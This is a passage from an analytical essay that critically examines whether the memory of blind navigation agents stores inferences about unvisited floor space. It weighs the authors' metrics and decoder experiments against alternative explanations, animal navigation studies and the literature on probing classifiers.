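$$D(A \to B) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \min_{b \in B} d(a, b)$$

where $|A|$ is the number of points on path $A$ and $d(a,b)$ is the walkable distance between two points. In words, one takes each point on $A$, finds the nearest point on $B$, and averages the distances.

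The result depends on the direction of the comparison. $D(\text{first} \to \text{second})$ is large if the first agent went to places that the second avoided, and $D(\text{second} \to \text{first})$ is large if the second agent went to places that the first never visited. Wijmans and colleagues measure detour removal as $D(\text{first} \to \text{second}) - D(\text{second} \to \text{first})$, and what they call free-space inference as $D(\text{second} \to \text{first})$ alone.

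Suppose the first agent takes the shortest route, which is 10 m long, but also walks 2 m into a dead end and 2 m back out. The second agent follows the same route but skips the dead end. Points in the dead end are on average 1 m from the second agent's path and make up 4 m of the first agent's 14 m, so $D(\text{first} \to \text{second})$ is about 0.29 m. The second agent never leaves the first agent's path, so $D(\text{second} \to \text{first})$ is 0. Detour removal is therefore about 0.29 m, and route efficiency rises from 71% to 100% even though the second agent covers no new ground.

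On the repeated trip, detour removal was 0.52 for second agents with the trained memory, compared with 0.21 for an empty memory and 0.23 for an untrained network's memory. The figures for the return trip were 0.51, 0.21 and 0.25. The controls score above zero because they find their own routes, which miss some of the first agent's detours by chance. The large difference between the trained memory and the controls, rather than a positive score alone, therefore shows that the agents used the trained memory.

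Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the second agent is more efficient because it removes detours, and this is the best-supported finding about how it saves distance. They suggest that this happens partly because the detours "are simply forgotten".

### How far the second agent strays from the old path

The claim that the second agent crosses unexplored floor rests on $D(\text{second} \to \text{first})$, the average distance from the second agent to the nearest point on the first agent's path. Wijmans and colleagues argue that this value would be zero if the second agent took the same path. They calculated it for episodes in which the first agent had scored below its average of 62.9, because a nearly perfect first trip leaves little to improve. The average was 0.32 m when the second agent repeated the trip (99% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.34 m) and 0.55 m on the return trip (0.52 to 0.59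 m). As an example of inferring free space, they describe an agent that crosses a room diagonally instead of following two sides.

It helps to work out what that example would look like in numbers. Take an empty room of 3 m by 4 m. The first agent follows the 4 m wall and then the 3 m wall to a door in the opposite corner, which takes 7 m. The second agent cuts straight across, which takes 5 m. When it has gone $s$ metres along the diagonal, its distance from the old path is

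$$d(s) = \min\big(0.6\,s,\; 0.8\,(5 - s)\big)$$

The first term is the distance to the long wall and the second is the distance to the short wall. The smaller of the two rises steadily to 1.71 m and then falls steadily to zero at the door. Its average is half the peak, about 0.86 m.

The measured 0.32 m is much less than this, but the second agent doesn't spend the whole trip crossing rooms. It would still average 0.32 m if a little over a third of its route consisted of such diagonals and the rest followed the old path exactly. To average the 0.55 m measured on the return trip, it would need diagonals for nearly two thirds of the route.

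However, an agent can stay about 0.3 m from the old path without taking any shortcut. For example, it could step 0.3 m away from the first wall, go round the room parallel to the old path, and step back to the door at the end. It would walk 7 m, exactly as far as the first agent, and its average distance from the old path would be 0.29 m.

Strictly speaking, the second agent has crossed new floor. Its body is 0.2 m wide, so when its centre is more than 0.2 m from the old path, it stands entirely on floor that the first agent's body never covered. At 0.32 m, a 12 cm gap separates the two strips of floor. But the agent only has to guess that the next third of a metre beside a walked strip is free. This is little evidence of whether it expects the middle of the room to be open.

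Some of the distance may come from the size of the agents' steps and turns rather than from a decision. The agents move forward in steps of 0.25 m, so two agents walking along the same straight line can stop at points up to 0.125 m apart. They also turn in steps of 10°, so a wall may run at up to 5° to the closest heading they can choose. An agent that leaves a wall at 5° is 0.35 m from it after 4 m. Even an agent that tried to repeat the old path would therefore often score above zero.

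If the formula uses one point for each step of the path, it also counts time steps instead of metres. An agent takes nine steps to turn 90° in place, so that place gets as much weight as 2.25 m of walking. This could raise or lower the average, depending on where the second agent turns.

### The missing comparison

A better baseline than zero would be the distance for second agents without a useful memory. Wijmans and colleagues report detour removal for all three kinds of starting memory, but they give distances from the old path only for agents with the trained memory:

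| Starting memory of the second agent | SPL | Detour removal, repeat / return | Distance from the first path, repeat / return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | about 72 | 0.21 / 0.21 | no figure |
| From an untrained network | about 72 | 0.23 / 0.25 | no figure |
| From the trained first agent | 85.0 | 0.52 / 0.51 | 0.32 m / 0.55 m |

(The SPL figures are for the repeated trip, and the two approximate ones follow from the gain of 13 points. The distances in the last column cover only the episodes in which the first agent did worse than average.)

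The missing figures matter because an agent with an empty memory has no record of where the first agent went, so it will often leave the old path by accident. Its average distance from that path could easily be more than 0.32 m. If so, the trained memory would be keeping the second agent closer to the old path instead of leading it away.

Readers can't recover the distances from the detour scores, because each score is the difference between two distances. A control with a detour score of 0.21 might have distances of 0.50 and 0.29 m, or 1.00 and 0.79 m.

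The return trip gives another reason to doubt that the distance measures shortcuts. The second agent strays much further from the old path on the way back than on the repeated trip, but it is no more efficient and removes detours to about the same extent. If the distance came mainly from useful shortcuts, straying further would probably bring some benefit. The comparison is loose because the distances come from the first agent's poorer episodes and the efficiency scores come from all of its episodes.

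The best evidence for real shortcuts is probably less formal. Wijmans and colleagues report that the second agent takes more direct paths than the first and rarely follows walls. The first agent spends most of its time next to a wall, so an agent that keeps away from walls must cross some floor that the first didn't. It therefore seems likely that the second agent sometimes cuts across a room. But the researchers don't report how often it does this, or how often agents with an empty memory do.

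A more informative test would compare the second agent's route with the shortest route over floor the first agent had covered. In the 3 m by 4 m room, the shortest such route is 7 m long. A second agent that reached the door in 5 m would have saved 2 m by using new floor, while one that stayed 0.3 m from the wall would have saved nothing. The test would also have to compare the savings with those of an agent with an empty memory.

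### Shortcuts without a map

If the second agent cuts across a room, it might do so because the memory marks the middle of the room as free, or simply because the goal lies in that direction. Animal researchers have been arguing about this kind of ambiguity for decades.

In 1946, Edward Tolman and two colleagues ran the classic experiment, known as the Sunburst maze. Rats learned a winding route to some food. The researchers then blocked the route and offered the rats a fan of 18 straight paths, one of which led almost directly to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 took that path, and no more than 9 took any other. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned a map of the area. But the only light in the room was a lamp behind the food, so the rats might have chosen the right path by heading for the lamp.

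In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) reviewed the original study and 12 published attempts to replicate it, 47 experiments in all. Animals or people took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32%, they preferred paths next to the one they had learned. Two of the studies that found shortcuts used human subjects, and both concluded that people relied mainly on a visual cue. Few of the other experiments found that the light guided the choice, so the light may not fully explain Tolman's result. Duvelle and Grieves still regard the maze alone as poor evidence for a map.

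The biologist Andrew Bennett had objected more broadly in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps?* (1996) that no experiment had conclusively shown that an animal had a cognitive map in Tolman's sense, because the new shortcuts always had a simpler explanation. One such explanation is path integration, in which an animal tracks its own movements and so always knows the direction and distance to its starting point.

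Desert ants can find a new shortcut in this way. Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, trained ants to visit two feeders, A and B, through separate channels that led out from the nest at 45° to each other. The plain walls hid the landscape, but the ants could see a strip of sky, which they use as a compass. In the test, the researchers removed feeder A and opened a channel from its location to that of feeder B, 4.1 m away. The ants had never walked this route.

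Of 60 ants that knew both feeders, 40 made their first turn back on the side where B had been, meaning they had first set off towards it. Of 17 control ants that knew only A, 8 went left and 9 went right. The narrow view of the sky distorts an ant's sense of direction by a predictable amount, and the ants' searches peaked closer to where this error would place feeder B than to its true location. This is strong evidence that they were navigating by direction and distance.

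Voegeli and colleagues think that an ant at feeder A recalls the stored position of B relative to the nest and walks until its own running position matches. If $\mathbf{r}_B$ is the position of B and $\mathbf{c}$ is the ant's current position, both measured from the nest, the remaining trip is

$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{r}_B - \mathbf{c}$$

The ant doesn't have to do this subtraction explicitly, because it only has to keep reducing the mismatch. Either way, it needs no information about the ground between A and B. It also didn't have to infer that the direct route was open, because the experimenters had put a channel there.

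Researchers still dispute whether insects also have maps. Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, built a neural network model of insect navigation from path integration and independent landmark memories. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees can store several vectors, each a direction and a distance, in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place. They see this as a plausible basis for shortcuts and a first requirement for a map made of these vectors.

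On the other side, *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* (2023) argues that bees navigate in ways the known behaviour of ants doesn't explain. When researchers move a bee to a new place, it first flies to where the feeder would have been if they hadn't moved the bee. From there it may head for the hive, the real feeder, or the point where the researchers released it. This would require the bee to know where it is in relation to several places. The second blind agent doesn't face such a test, since it has a single goal and receives the coordinates.

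### How far the empty-memory control answers the objection

The objection is especially strong for the blind agents. An ant has to keep track of its position and remember where the feeder is, but the second agent receives its exact position and the goal's coordinates at every step. Subtracting one from the other gives the direction of the goal. If the agent is at $(0, 0)$ in the 3 m by 4 m room and the goal is at $(4, 3)$, the difference points along the diagonal, so the agent could set off across the middle of the room without knowing what is there.

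The control with an empty memory partly answers this. It receives the same coordinates and position readings, so it has the same sense of direction, yet it scores 13 points lower. The second agent's performance must therefore come partly from the trained memory, not only from a sense of direction.

But the transplanted memory could be only a record of what the first agent encountered. Suppose the goal is several rooms away, and the memory contains only the walls that the first agent hit and the door through which it left the room. The second agent can work out the direction of the door in the same way as the direction of the goal, and walk straight towards the door. If a table is in the way, the agent will bump into it and go round. An agent with an empty memory can't head for the door, because it doesn't know where the door is. The trained memory would then improve the score and lead the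 second agent across new floor, even though it contained no guess about the middle of the room.

The first agent couldn't have taken this route either, even though it had the same sense of direction. It had to find the door first, and following walls is a good way to find doors. So the second agent may stay away from the walls only because it already knows a way through, while the first was still searching for one. The second agent might also be guessing where the floor is free, based on the memory or its own weights, but the scores can be explained without such a guess.

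### Navigation from memory alone

In one experiment, Wijmans and colleagues set the second agent's position and heading readings to zero, so it had to rely on the transplanted memory and its own previous actions. The agent's movements in the simulator have no random error, so it can in principle track its position by counting steps and turns.

This proved hard to learn, and the researchers had to change the reward used in training. For every action except stopping, it became

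$$r_t = -10\,\frac{\Delta d}{d_0} - 0.25\,\Delta\theta$$

where $d_0$ is the walkable distance from the starting point to the goal, $\Delta d$ is the change in the remaining distance, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the angle between the agent's heading and the shortest path. The first term makes progress count in proportion to the length of the trip. On a 5 m trip, a step of 0.25 m towards the goal earns 0.5. The second term rewards the agent for turning in the right direction. Without it, agents had trouble learning to turn round at the start of the return trip, when they almost always face the wrong way.

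With this help in training, the second agent often completed trips of up to about 5 m. It did better on the return trip than on the repeated one. Wijmans and colleagues attribute this to the starting direction, since on the return trip the agent can make progress just by turning round and walking forward. On the repeated trip, the first agent's final direction doesn't indicate how to set off.

The result is more impressive than the short distance suggests. Without position readings, the agent can't detect collisions in its usual way, so it will tend to lose track of its position if it hits a wall. None of the test routes is close to a straight line, so there is usually an obstacle to get around. To succeed regularly, the second agent needs to get both the goal's location and which way to go from the memory.

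But the second agent could get that information by following the old path, at least where the first agent had found a reasonable route. Over a few metres, a record of visited positions would be enough for this. Wijmans and colleagues don't report how far the second agent strayed from the old path on these trips, or how an agent with an empty memory would have done under the same conditions. The experiment is good evidence that the memory stores the geometry of a short trip in a form that another network can learn to use, but it doesn't establish whether that geometry includes any floor beside the path.

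## Can unvisited space be read out of the memory?

The second agent's routes are indirect evidence, because they depend on both what the memory contains and how that agent uses it. For a more direct test, Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to turn the first agent's memory into an occupancy map, which they compared with the real floor plan. The first agent is blind, so it senses only the ground it crosses and the obstacles it hits. If the map is reliably correct away from the agent's path, then either the agent or the decoder must have inferred what is there.

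### Turning 3,072 numbers into a floor plan

The researchers froze the agent so that training the decoder could not change what the agent stored. They sent the agent through its training buildings and saved its memory at 30 evenly spaced moments of each trip, including the last. They then trained the decoder to produce the true map from each saved memory. They tested the decoder on 5,000 episodes in buildings that neither it nor the agent had trained on, giving it only the memory from the end of each trip.

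Two ordinary network layers reduce the 3,072 numbers to 512 and then expand these to 4,608, arranged as a grid of 6 by 6 cells with 128 numbers in each. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights everywhere on a grid, then double the resolution four times, to 96 by 96 cells. These layers also receive each cell's coordinates, so they can treat the middle of the map differently from its edges. The decoder gives each cell one score for "free" and one for "blocked".

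This decoder is much more powerful than the weighted sum that detected collisions. Its first two layers alone have nearly 4 million weights, compared with about 3,000 for the collision decoder. It therefore has ample capacity to learn for itself how buildings are laid out.

The researchers limited its predictions to cells within 2.5 m of the agent's path, since a blind agent can hardly know anything about a room at the other end of the house. Even so, the agent never visited most of this area. Along a straight path, the area is 5 m wide, and the agent's body covers only 0.2 m of that width, or 4%.

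### How good is a score of 32.5%?

Wijmans and colleagues scored the maps by intersection over union, or IoU. If $P$ is the set of cells that the decoder marks as free and $T$ is the set that really is free, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P \cup T|}$$

The numerator counts the cells in both sets, and the denominator counts the cells in at least one of them. Suppose that 10 of the 25 cells in a small map are free. The decoder marks 8 cells as free and is right about 6 of them. The union contains 10 + 8 − 6 = 12 cells, so the IoU is 6/12, or 50%. Ordinary accuracy would be 76%, because the decoder also gets 13 blocked cells right. IoU gives no credit for those. (One could also calculate IoU for the blocked cells. The paper doesn't specify which it used, and the examples here assume free cells.)

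The average IoU was 32.5% with the trained agent's memory. The researchers also trained a decoder on the memory of an untrained network that they had moved along the same paths, as in the experiment with the second agent. That decoder averaged 12.5%. A difference this large over 5,000 episodes is very unlikely to be chance. The researchers used the same validation buildings to decide when to stop training the decoders and to test them, which can raise scores a little, but this applies to both decoders.

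Learning to navigate therefore made the memory much more useful for drawing maps. But an untrained LSTM soon loses old content, so its decoder probably had little information about where most of the path went. The 20-point gap could come largely from the trained agent's better record of its path, even if its memory held no guesses about the floor beside it.

The maps are also far from accurate in absolute terms. If a map with an IoU of 32.5% marks the right number of cells as free, only about half of those cells really are free. A simple case shows how little a decoder might need to know to reach this score. Suppose the agent follows one wall of a long, straight corridor 1.5 m wide, with nothing but blocked cells beyond the walls:

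| What the decoder marks as free | IoU |
|---|---|
| Only the 0.2 m strip that the agent's body covered | 13% |
| A strip 0.5 m wide that includes the agent's path | 33% |
| Everything within 2.5 m of the path | 30% |
| The whole corridor and nothing else | 100% |

So a decoder could score 33% by drawing the path a bit too thick, or 30% by marking everything as free without using the memory. Scores in real houses could differ, and the second strategy would do better where more of the surrounding floor is free. Wijmans and colleagues don't report how much of it was free, so we can't tell whether their decoder would beat that strategy.

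The score of the untrained network's memory doesn't settle this either, because of how the researchers trained the decoders. For each cell, a decoder paid the penalty

$$-\alpha\,(1-p)^2 \log p$$

where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct answer. The factor $(1-p)^2$ reduces the penalty for cells that the decoder already gets right with confidence, so that training concentrates on difficult ones. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.75 for blocked cells and 0.25 for free ones. Wrongly marking a blocked cell as free therefore cost three times as much as the opposite mistake. With these weights, the best policy is to mark a cell as free only if the probability that it is free exceeds 75%.

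A decoder with little information will rarely reach 75%, so it will mark few cells as free and get a low IoU. This could partly explain a score of 12.5%. The weighting could also have lowered the trained memory's score, since marking more of the uncertain cells as free might have increased the overlap.

Balanced accuracy would have been a useful second measure, but the researchers report it only for agents with depth cameras. It averages the accuracy on free cells and on blocked cells, so marking every cell as free scores only 50%. One decoder for the depth-camera agents scored 53.1%, barely better than chance, and still had an IoU of 42.9%.

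### The second wall

The most striking evidence is that when the agent has travelled close to one wall, the decoder draws a second wall parallel to it, so the map shows a corridor. The agent can't see and never touched the second wall, so no reading in the episode shows directly that it exists. Wijmans and colleagues describe the decoder as "commonly able to make accurate predictions about unvisited locations", but they base this on example maps and don't report how often the decoder does this.

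The main text shows a good map and an average one. The appendix adds a very poor one and, for comparison, an average map from the untrained network's memory. The researchers acknowledge that the decoder sometimes makes large mistakes. An IoU of 32.5% suggests that it often gets large parts of the map wrong. Some of this error is unavoidable because the 2.5 m band can extend through a wall into the next room, and the agent's readings may contain almost no clues about what is there.

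The decoder can draw a second wall on the map without much confidence that the wall exists. Because mistakes about blocked cells count three times as much, it should mark a cell as blocked whenever the probability that the cell is blocked exceeds 25%. In the earlier example of an agent beside a wall, the probability that a cell further out was blocked fell from 0.62 to 0.43 after a clear step sideways. The cell was then more likely free than blocked, but a decoder with this weighting would still draw it as blocked.

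The more important test is whether the decoder draws the second wall in the right places. If it drew one whenever the agent followed a wall, it would need only a record of the first wall, and it would be right in corridors but wrong in large rooms. If it usually drew the second wall in corridors and left it out in large rooms, it would have to be using other clues from the episode, such as sideways steps or the positions of doors. Wijmans and colleagues don't compare corridors with rooms in this way.

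The second wall the decoder predicts fits the paper's caveat that the memory is "necessary but not sufficient" for predicting unseen places. The decoder needs the location of the wall the agent found before it can place another one opposite, but a record of what the agent encountered is enough to supply that location.

A decoder could learn to fill in what a record leaves out. *Occupancy Anticipation for Efficient Exploration and Navigation* (2020) describes a network trained to predict which areas outside the visible region are free or blocked, using only an agent's current camera and depth images. The images don't show those areas, so the network itself must fill them in. The map decoder for the blind agents could have learned to do the same.

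### Separating visited from unvisited floor

The average IoU combines the floor the agent walked on, the cells just beside it and cells up to 2.5 m away. A record is enough to get the first group right, and usually the second, because a cell next to walked floor is often free. Only accuracy on the more distant cells provides much evidence of inference.

Reporting the score by distance from the path would separate these two possibilities, for example with separate scores for cells within 0.25 m, between 0.25 and 1 m, and beyond 1 m. Balanced accuracy would be better than IoU here, because IoU depends heavily on the share of free cells, which probably changes with distance. If performance fell to chance beyond 0.25 m, the decoder would essentially be drawing a thick path, whereas performance well above chance beyond 1 m would mean the maps contain real information about unvisited floor.

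Even that result would not show whether the agent or the decoder had made the inference. Determining this would also require the scores of a decoder that received a map of the visited floor instead of the memory. The researchers had trained another decoder of the same design that could have provided something close to half of this comparison. It marks every place the agent has been. They used it only to make pictures of what the agent remembers, but its scores would have indicated how much of the path can be recovered from the memory.

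### How accurately the memory records the path

So far, the simplest alternative to stored guesses has been that the agent's memory holds a good record of the trip. Wijmans and colleagues also tested how good that record is by training decoders to recover the agent's earlier positions from its current memory.

They trained a separate decoder for each interval of $k$ steps, up to 256. Each was a three-layer network that predicted the displacement between the agent's current position $s_t$ and its position $k$ steps earlier, $s_{t-k}$. If $\hat{s}_{t-k}$ is the predicted earlier position, the relative error is

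$$\frac{\lVert \hat{s}_{t-k} - s_{t-k} \rVert}{\lVert s_{t-k} - s_t \rVert}$$

The relative error is the prediction error divided by the distance between the agent's current position and the position being predicted. If the two positions are 4 m apart and the prediction is off by 1 m, the relative error is 0.25. Always predicting the current position gives a relative error of exactly 1.

At 100 steps back, the average relative error was 0.55 and the average miss was 1.0 m. To estimate chance performance, the researchers trained decoders on memories from unrelated trips. These decoders had a relative error of 1.0 and missed by 3.2 m. The memory therefore retains a good deal of information about the path.

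The memory doesn't seem to be an exact log, though. The agent received its exact position at every step, so a log of those readings would give the answer without error. A miss of 1 m is five times the width of the agent's body and could put it on the wrong side of a wall. Some of the error may come from the decoder, which might not extract everything the memory contains, so the result is a lower limit on the quality of the record.

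The blind agent's sensors make keeping such a record unusually easy. Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation*, tested LSTMs, GRUs and newer recurrent designs. These networks were good at remembering sequences but had trouble combining observations from different viewpoints into one spatial picture. If an obstacle is 2 m ahead of a robot and the robot turns 90° to the left, the obstacle is now 2 m to its right. A robot that stores positions relative to its own body has to update all of them whenever it moves:

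$$\mathbf{p}' = R\,\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{t}$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is the obstacle's old position relative to the robot, $\mathbf{p}'$ is the new one, and $R$ and $\mathbf{t}$ are the rotation and shift that account for the robot's movement. The blind agent can skip this calculation because its readings use fixed coordinates. A wall 3 m north of the start stays there in those coordinates wherever the agent goes. Fixed coordinates seem to explain the successful decoding from blind agents better than contact sensing, the explanation Yang and colleagues give, because those agents have no contact sensor.

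An experiment on agents without a position sensor supports this. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a GRU memory to survive in a simulated world of 96 by 96 squares by finding food and water and avoiding predators. The agents could see only a window of 9 by 11 squares around them. Linear decoders recovered the agents' past positions better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps back.

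However, these agents were also trained to predict their own position relative to the start. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained agents by reward alone, decoding fell to chance. Those agents also did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones, so the missing information could have helped them. The result suggests that reward for reaching goals or surviving doesn't by itself guarantee a usable record of where the agent has been, although a more powerful decoder might still have found some trace of the path. The blind agents learned to keep such a record without an extra objective, probably in part because they received their exact position at every step.

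### Forgetting detours

The record is also uneven. Wijmans and colleagues noticed that their decoders made systematic errors about detours. In the 216 episodes where they had marked detours by hand, they compared the decoders' errors for past positions on detours with those for past positions on ordinary stretches.

Positions on detours were harder to decode, and the researchers conclude that the agent forgets detours. They treated the last 10% of each detour as its exit, which was easier to decode than the rest. A memory that drops the dead end but keeps the place where the agent got back on course would be well suited to finding the way again.

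However, part of the difference may come from the use of relative error, which divides the miss by the distance between the agent's past and current positions. A detour brings the agent back towards places it has just been, which shortens that distance. If the agent walks 4 m into a dead end and 3 m back out, it is 1 m from where it started, and a 1 m miss in locating that starting point gives a relative error of 1. After 7 m on a straight path, the same miss would give a relative error of 0.14.

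The comparison group makes this worse. The researchers counted a past position as ordinary only if no detour separated it from the present, so they compared detours with the simplest parts of the path. This might also help explain why exits were easier to decode, since the agent has completed most of the loop by then. Reporting the error in metres, for pairs of positions equally far apart, would remove much of the problem.

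The decoder that marks all visited places was less confident about a detour than about the rest of the path, and this evidence doesn't depend on relative error. But Wijmans and colleagues show this for only one example, and irregular loops may be harder to draw. The second agent skips detours, which is also consistent with forgetting, although an agent with a complete record could skip them too. The memory probably preserves detours less well, but we don't know how much less.

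If so, the memory is selective. This is unsurprising in a network that learns only from reward, because remembering every turn in a dead end rarely helps the agent reach its goal. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* similarly describes its simulated drone's memory, which retains information no longer in the drone's current readings, as a "learned, task-dependent information state".

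Forgetting dead ends makes the memory more selective than a literal record, but it adds no guess about floor that the agent never crossed. It may even make the map worse, because a dead end is useless in a route but shows where walls are, and a good floor plan would include them. The map decoder had to predict the cells within 2.5 m of everywhere the agent had been, including detours. If the agent had forgotten the detours, the maps should be less accurate there than along the rest of the path. The researchers had the labels to check this, but they report only one average for the whole map.

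## Is the inference in the memory or in the network that reads it?

The most serious objection to the claim that the memory contains anticipatory inferences is that the networks reading it could have made those inferences instead. Even if the blind agent's memory contained only a good record of its path and collisions, the decoder could still draw a second wall, and the second agent could still cut across a room. Both networks had learned from hundreds of houses, so either could read the record and fill in the unseen floor from its own weights. This objection is compatible with both experimental results and concerns only where the inference took place.

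### How a plain record could produce both results

Wijmans and colleagues trained the map decoder with the right answer for every cell it had to predict, but trained the agent only with a reward that depended indirectly on where the walls were. The decoder's training was therefore better suited to teaching it how houses are usually laid out, and it probably learned at least something about this.

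The second agent could similarly have learned to walk straight towards a recorded door. In most training rooms this would work and earn more reward than following the walls, so training would strengthen the habit even if the transplanted memories contained nothing about the floor in between.

Wijmans and colleagues consider whether the two agents' training was comparable. They point out that if the transplanted memory were useless, the second agent would have to learn to ignore it as well as to navigate, so it should do worse than the first agent. Instead, it did much better. This is a good argument that the memory is useful, but an accurate record of what the first agent saw would be useful too.

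The control memories don't answer the objection, because neither contains a good record:

| What the reading network receives | Record of the path | Guesses about unvisited floor |
|---|---|---|
| Empty memory | None | None |
| Memory of an untrained network | Poor, especially for early steps | None |
| Memory of the trained agent | Fairly good | Unknown |
| The exact path and collisions | Complete | None |

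Wijmans and colleagues tested everything here except the literal-record control, in which the reader receives the exact path and collisions. Without it, the trained memory's advantage over the other controls could come from its better record, from stored guesses or from both. This control would show how much a record can explain by itself.

An untrained network can be a strong control in other fields. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained decoders to identify each word's part of speech from the internal numbers of ELMo, a language model. A decoder that used only weighted sums labeled 96.6% of words correctly from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from an untrained network given the same word codes. The untrained network probably did so well because it preserved each word's identity, which is often enough to tell its part of speech. The same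 control is much weaker for navigation, where a useful record has to cover hundreds of steps.

### How much a reader can infer by itself

The objection assumes that a network can fill in unseen floor from observations alone. *Occupancy Anticipation for Efficient Exploration and Navigation* (Santhosh Ramakrishnan, Ziad Al-Halah and Kristen Grauman, 2020) showed that this is possible, at least with a camera. Its scores reflect what was feasible at the time.

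The system first turns a single depth image into a top-down map of the area in front of the camera. Each cell is 2.5 cm wide and counts as free, blocked or unknown, depending on what the camera can see within about 3 m. A second network completes this map. It compresses the map in several stages and expands it again, which lets it use the overall layout to fill in the details. It learned from the true layouts of scanned buildings, including areas behind furniture, around corners and outside the camera's view.

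They tested the system on 1,034 views from buildings that they had not used in training. The table gives the IoU for free cells, for blocked cells and the mean of the two:

| Method | Free | Blocked | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark every cell as free | 30.1% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Map only what the depth camera sees | 14.5% | 24.1% | 19.3% |
| Complete the depth map with the trained network | 50.4% | 61.9% | 56.1% |
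| Complete it using colour images as well | 51.5% | 61.5% | 56.5% |

The depth version is close to the case the objection describes. Its input is a map of what the camera saw, with everything else left unknown. The trained network raised the mean from 19.3% to 56.1% without any memory of earlier steps. Most of that gain must come from cells the camera couldn't see, because the input already showed the others.

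The floor that the network inferred also affected the agent's routes, for better and worse. Ramakrishnan and colleagues put the network into a navigation system that builds a map and plans paths across it. With a depth camera, the share of goals reached rose from 86.6% to 91.3% and the average trip fell from 226 to 195 steps, though SPL rose only from 76.8 to 77.8. In one exploration run, the network wrongly predicted that a narrow corridor was blocked, and the agent got stuck in one part of the house.

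However, a depth image contains far more clues than a blind agent's trip. It can show the edge of a doorway or the end of a wall several metres away, while the blind agent has only the narrow path it travelled and some collisions. We therefore can't predict from the 56.1% score whether a reader of the blind agent's record would recover most of the 32.5% that Wijmans and colleagues measured, or very little of it.

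### What a decoder's score means

Researchers who study language models have developed ways to measure how much of the work a decoder does. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, in which the correct answers are arbitrary. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. If "dog" happened to become a preposition, it was a preposition in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a decoder can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

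$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They found large differences between decoders that looked equally good on the real task. These results are for ELMo's first layer:

| Decoder | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums only | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
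| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The hidden layer of 1,000 units improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the arbitrary one. Hewitt and Liang therefore compare decoders to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

They also found that the larger decoder often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", where the correct label was singular. They suspect that it detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them. A map decoder could make the same kind of mistake if it combined "there is a wall here" with "corridors have two walls".

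But a control task with random labels wouldn't settle the question about floor plans, because it measures how well a decoder can memorise. Wijmans and colleagues tested their decoder in new houses, where memorised floor plans are of little use. The decoder may instead have learned regularities that also hold in the new houses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That doesn't follow for floor plans, because a decoder could be bad at memorising random labels and still be good at placing a second wall opposite the first.

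Researchers can design other controls to test for a shortcut they suspect. The decoders in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a decoder could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the true labels among states from the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. All 50 decoders for the main layers beat this control.

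Researchers could shuffle floor-plan labels among cells at the same distance from the agent's path. A decoder trained on the shuffled labels could learn that nearby cells are more often free, but nothing about a particular house. Using it as a baseline would account for accuracy that comes from distance alone, but wouldn't show whether the agent or the decoder had inferred the rest of the floor plan.

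### Simple or powerful decoders

A common response is to use only simple decoders, on the grounds that they can't do much inference themselves. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite. They hold that the purpose of a decoder is to estimate how much Shannon information a representation $M$ contains about some property $Y$. A decoder $q$ can only give a lower limit:

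$$I(M;Y) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid M)$$

Here $H_q(Y \mid M)$ is the decoder's average penalty on the true answers. A better decoder has a lower penalty, which brings the limit closer to the true value. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best decoder they can find, however complex. On this view, it makes no difference whether the decoder "learned the task" or the representation "contained the answer".

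This is right if the question is how much information the memory contains in total. But measuring Shannon information can't show where the inference took place, and Pimentel and colleagues themselves say that ease of extraction needs a more precise definition. Testing the claim about blind agents therefore still requires a reader with limited power.

But simple decoders can miss information that a network stores in a complicated form. When Hewitt and Liang decoded grammatical links between words from the language model ELMo, their simplest decoder reached 89.0% accuracy and their largest 93.9%. ELMo might store the additional links in a form that the simplest decoder can't read, or the largest decoder might have worked them out itself.

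In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) considers absolute claims about a representation's quality hard to justify, but thinks representations can be compared with good controls. Belinkov suggests also measuring the decoder's complexity when the question is how easily a property can be extracted. For the blind agent, this means comparing the memory with the record several times, using decoders of increasing power.

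Researchers can occasionally do without a trained decoder. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. It reads the network's plans directly from individual channels of its memory, so a trained decoder can't have supplied them. But that memory has the same grid layout as the puzzle, which makes its channels much easier to interpret than the 3,072 unordered numbers in the blind agent's memory.

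### One memory, two decoders

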